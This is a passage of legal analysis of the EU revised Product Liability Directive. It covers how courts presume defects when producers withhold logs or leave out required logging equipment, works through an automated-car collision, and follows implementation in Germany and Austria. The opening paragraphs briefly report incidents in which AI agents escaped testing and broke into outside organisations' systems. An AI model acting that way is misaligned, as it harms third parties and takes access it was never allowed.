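The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so on 6 October. It thought governments were unlikely to agree (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). On 3 December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the vote to firm opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members' fear of damaging their case in another lawsuit.

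The question came up again in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. The Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

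Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He blamed "big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, and said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had pointed out in an interview that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

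Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act to cover the testing and development of AI. Reviving the 2022 text would not achieve this, because its Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems and most general-purpose agents are not high-risk. A company whose systems an escaped agent had damaged usually could not have used Article 3 to obtain the agent's logs.

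## Missing and withheld logs in the revised Product Liability Directive

Only natural persons can claim for their losses under the revised Product Liability Directive, so it would also not help a company whose systems an escaped agent had damaged. For people who suffer injury, or lose property or private data, the European Union has adopted rules that cover both withheld and missing logs, though not equally well. The rules apply to every kind of product, including software that runs in the cloud, not only to high-risk AI systems. If the producer withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume this if the producer left out logging equipment that the law required.

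### When the producer withholds a log

Under Article 9(1), a victim who has sued can ask for relevant evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If the defendant then fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume a defect.

The directive's wording leaves open whether the presumption applies only when the defendant disobeys a court order, or also when the defendant ignores the victim's request during the case. Germany's bill to implement the directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), requires a court order. According to the bill's attached explanation, a claim will usually be plausible if the victim sets out a coherent case and concrete indications give it some probability.

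The victim may get more than raw data. Recital 42 of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the approved text of the directive, extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying its data. Under Article 9(6), the court can also order the defendant to present evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. In the two-car collision, the producer of A's car might have to extract the last minute of signals from a mass of sensor data and label them. This partly addresses Bertolini and Episcopo's worry about the cost of engineers, since the producer would do some of the engineer's work. But a court might find the effort disproportionate for a small claim.

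Article 9 lets a victim obtain evidence only from the defendant. If the log is stored in A's car and the producer has no access to it, B cannot use Article 9 to get it, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A similar problem arises when the producer is outside the EU. The victim can then sue the importer, which may be easier, but an importer that merely brings in the cars probably has no access to the producer's servers. It would have no logs to disclose and would not face the presumption, so the victim would do better to sue the producer as well.

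The producer can also ask B for her own car's log if it needs it for its defence (Article 9(2)). If she refuses, no presumption arises, although one might have under the Expert Group's proposals. National law determines the consequences.

The presumption in Article 10(2)(a) is narrower than the one in finding 22, because the court presumes only a defect, even if the withheld log mattered for something else. Suppose B has already proved that the software in A's car sometimes sends the wrong signal, and the parties disagree only about whether it did so on the day in question. If the producer withholds the log that would settle this, the court presumes the defect B has already proved, and she must still establish causation another way.

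### When the product lacks required logging

Article 10(2)(b) requires a court to presume a defect if the victim shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". According to recital 46, the presumption extends to products without the means to log their operation, where EU or national law requires such means. This is the directive's nearest equivalent to the Expert Group's rule on failure to log.

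A car brakes and steers just as well without a recorder, so it is hard to see how the duty to fit one protects B against a collision.

A court could nevertheless follow the recital. The legislators chose missing logging equipment as an example, and the example would be nearly useless if logging duties never met the article's condition. The presumption also makes sense as a rule of evidence, because the producer's breach has deprived the victim of proof. Logging duties also protect people indirectly. Logs under the AI Act are supposed to help producers and operators notice dangerous situations, and authorities use data from event data recorders to study accidents, which may make later cars safer.

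Alternatively, a court could hold the victim to the article's wording, which a recital cannot override. The recital's sentence about logging follows one about requirements that protect people from harm, so the court could limit it to logging that protects people too. For example, if the law required an insulin pump to record its doses so that a doctor could spot an error, a pump without that record would be more dangerous. The AI Act's logging duty would have a good chance of qualifying even under this narrower reading, because one of its purposes is to identify dangerous situations. It is less clear that a duty to fit an event data recorder would qualify. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty, which exists only for official checks, would almost certainly not qualify.

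The recital's example is so general that the legislators can hardly have meant only logs that prevent accidents. But the article's condition has to exclude something. A court could give effect to both by asking whether the required log would have covered the risk that caused the harm. It would then presume a defect if scan software without a required log missed a tumour, but not if the computer running the software gave somebody an electric shock. This test would also be close to finding 20, which tied the duty to log to the technology's particular risks. No court can have decided the point yet, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

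Germany's federal government repeats the recital's example in its explanation without asking whether a recorder protects anyone. It also leaves out the words "as required". Read literally, its sentence would cover products that no law requires to log. This is probably careless shortening, since the provision being explained still requires a breach of a mandatory requirement.

For new AI software, the dispute will matter little until the AI Act's logging duties start.

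### From a defect to compensation

Even if the court presumes a defect, the victim must still prove her damage and that the defect caused it (Article 10(1)). Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation if she has established the defect and her damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, according to recital 47. A presumed defect that the producer has failed to disprove should probably count as established, though the article does not settle this.

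It is less clear which defect the court has presumed. If the defect is that A's car tends to signal that it will wait and then drive off, a collision is a typical result. But if the defect is the missing recorder, Article 10(3) doesn't help B, because missing recorders do not typically cause collisions. Recital 46 therefore helps her only if the court presumes the defect she alleges, which a recorder might have revealed. That would be a sensible rule, but the directive doesn't state it explicitly.

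Article 10(4) is for victims who still cannot prove their case after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim faces excessive difficulties, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that the defect or the link is likely. Under recital 48, she must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them, and in a case about AI she need not explain the system's specific characteristics. This could help someone who has received a log but cannot work out what it means.

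The article is less useful to someone with no log. The words "in particular" allow for difficulties other than complexity, such as missing data, but B still has to show that her version is likely, perhaps with only her own account as evidence. The article also applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", so a producer that had disclosed nothing might argue that it does not apply. A court should reject that argument, because accepting it would reward the producer for withholding the log.

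The German government considers Article 10(4) a lower standard of proof rather than a true presumption. The lower standard matters in Germany, where the victim would otherwise need full proof. In a common law country such as Ireland, showing that something is "likely" may be no easier than meeting the ordinary standard of proof.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions (Article 10(5)). Recital 48 describes Article 10(4) as easing the victim's task without reversing the burden of proof. That description is fair, because the victim still has to prove a likelihood. It would be less accurate for Article 10(2), whose presumptions have much the same effect as a reversal on the question of defect.

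### The collision as a claim against the producer

Suppose A's car reached the market in 2027, and B sues the car's producer instead of A. B alleges that A's car signalled hers to go first and then went first itself. The outcome depends on what happened to the data.

| What happened to the data | Revised directive | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The producer withholds the log of the signals | The court presumes a defect, and probably the causal link | The court presumes the signal and the manoeuvre |
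| The car lacks an event data recorder that the law requires | The court may presume a defect, but the causal link is doubtful | The court presumes what the recorder would have shown |
| The producer deleted the log before B sued | No presumption from the deletion | Presumption, though perhaps not if the deletion was lawful |
| The car never logged signals, and no law required it to | No presumption from the missing log | Presumption, if logging was appropriate and proportionate |

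Once B has made her claim plausible, the directive works about as well for her as finding 22 would have when the producer withholds the log. Her own car's log or a witness might be enough to make the claim plausible. The producer could try to show that its software worked properly, but the log it refuses to hand over is the most obvious proof.

If the required recorder is missing, the directive could be more generous to B than the 2019 proposal. Under finding 22, B would have had a presumption that A's car went first, but she would still have had to prove the signal, because event data recorders need not store messages between cars. Under the directive, a court that followed recital 46 would presume a defect, even though the recorder could not have shown the whole defect, while a court that required B to satisfy the article's wording would make no presumption.

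The directive is weakest where the producer has deleted the log. The producer then has no log at its disposal, and the car met any requirement to be able to log because it was equipped to do so. Even if a law required the producer to keep the log for longer, that would be a duty on the producer, whereas Article 10(2)(b) concerns requirements that the product has to meet. B would be in a stronger position if the producer deleted the log after she had asked the court for it, because the log was still at the producer's disposal when the duty to disclose arose. The directive does not provide for orders to preserve evidence, so B cannot rely on it to stop an earlier deletion.

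As under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a producer with an incriminating log would do best to delete it before anyone sues. Article 10(4) may weaken this incentive by improving B's chances without the log. A producer might also want logs to defend itself under Article 11, which lets it escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But this defence is generally unavailable for software that remains within the producer's control, so it gives the maker of an automated car little reason to keep logs.

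The 2019 proposal differs most from the directive when no law required the data to be logged. Finding 20 would almost certainly have required automated cars to log their signals. The directive has no logging duty of its own, and its presumption about missing equipment applies only if another law imposed one. B could try Article 10(2)(c), which covers obvious malfunctions. But the example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, and a collision between two moving cars is less obviously a sign that one of them malfunctioned.

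B's best hope may be a log from another crash. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If cars with the same software version count as a series, proof from the other crash could establish the defect in A's car. B would still have to show that the defect caused her own accident.

### Operators, insurers and national law

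B cannot sue A under the directive merely because A operated the car. But Article 4 treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer, so a hospital that built its own scan software could face the presumptions, while one that bought the software would not. An operator that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can also be liable as its manufacturer.

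In Germany, the keeper and driver of a car remain liable under road traffic law. The federal government expects motor insurers to keep settling claims and then, where appropriate, to seek reimbursement from the car's producer. The party that wants the log may therefore often be an insurer. Article 5(2) allows claims by those who have taken over the victim's rights, so an insurer in that position could also use Articles 9 and 10. Unlike B, it could spread the cost of an engineer over many accidents.

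Article 3 bars member states from adopting rules that diverge from the directive, including stricter ones, unless the directive allows them. A national law requiring courts to presume a defect whenever a producer had deleted a log would probably be unlawful. But the directive leaves the standard of proof and the sanctions for failing to disclose evidence to national law. A judge might therefore be able to count a suspicious deletion against the producer when weighing the evidence as a whole, as long as this did not become a fixed presumption.

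Article 2(4) leaves claims based on something other than a defect, such as fault, to national law. Because the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a country could adopt finding 22 in full for these claims, against both producers and operators. If B then sued the producer for both carelessness and a defect, a deleted log might give her a presumption on the carelessness claim that the court could not apply to the defect claim.

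### Progress in Germany and Austria

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The German government sent its bill to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in February. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that week. The new rules apply from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

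The bill follows Articles 9 and 10 closely. Its provisions on evidence do not mention destroyed records, so a German court would have to apply general rules of civil procedure, within the limits of Article 3. Appeal courts would have to publish their final judgments in product liability cases, which should make it easier to see how they treat missing recorders.

The German government and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, disagreed about how often victims would ask for evidence. The government estimated that disclosure would cost the states' courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. It assumed that parties would request disclosure in 10 percent of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes on average. The Bundesrat replied that claimants lose nothing by asking, and that the formalities alone could take half an hour. The Bundesrat is probably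 right about the incentive, and if so, requests for producers' logs are likely to become routine.

Austria is further behind. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament. Because a directive ordinarily binds governments rather than private companies, an Austrian victim generally cannot invoke Article 9 against a producer until Austria passes its law. Her access to the producer's logs will depend on existing Austrian law, unless the eventual legislation applies retroactively from 9 December.
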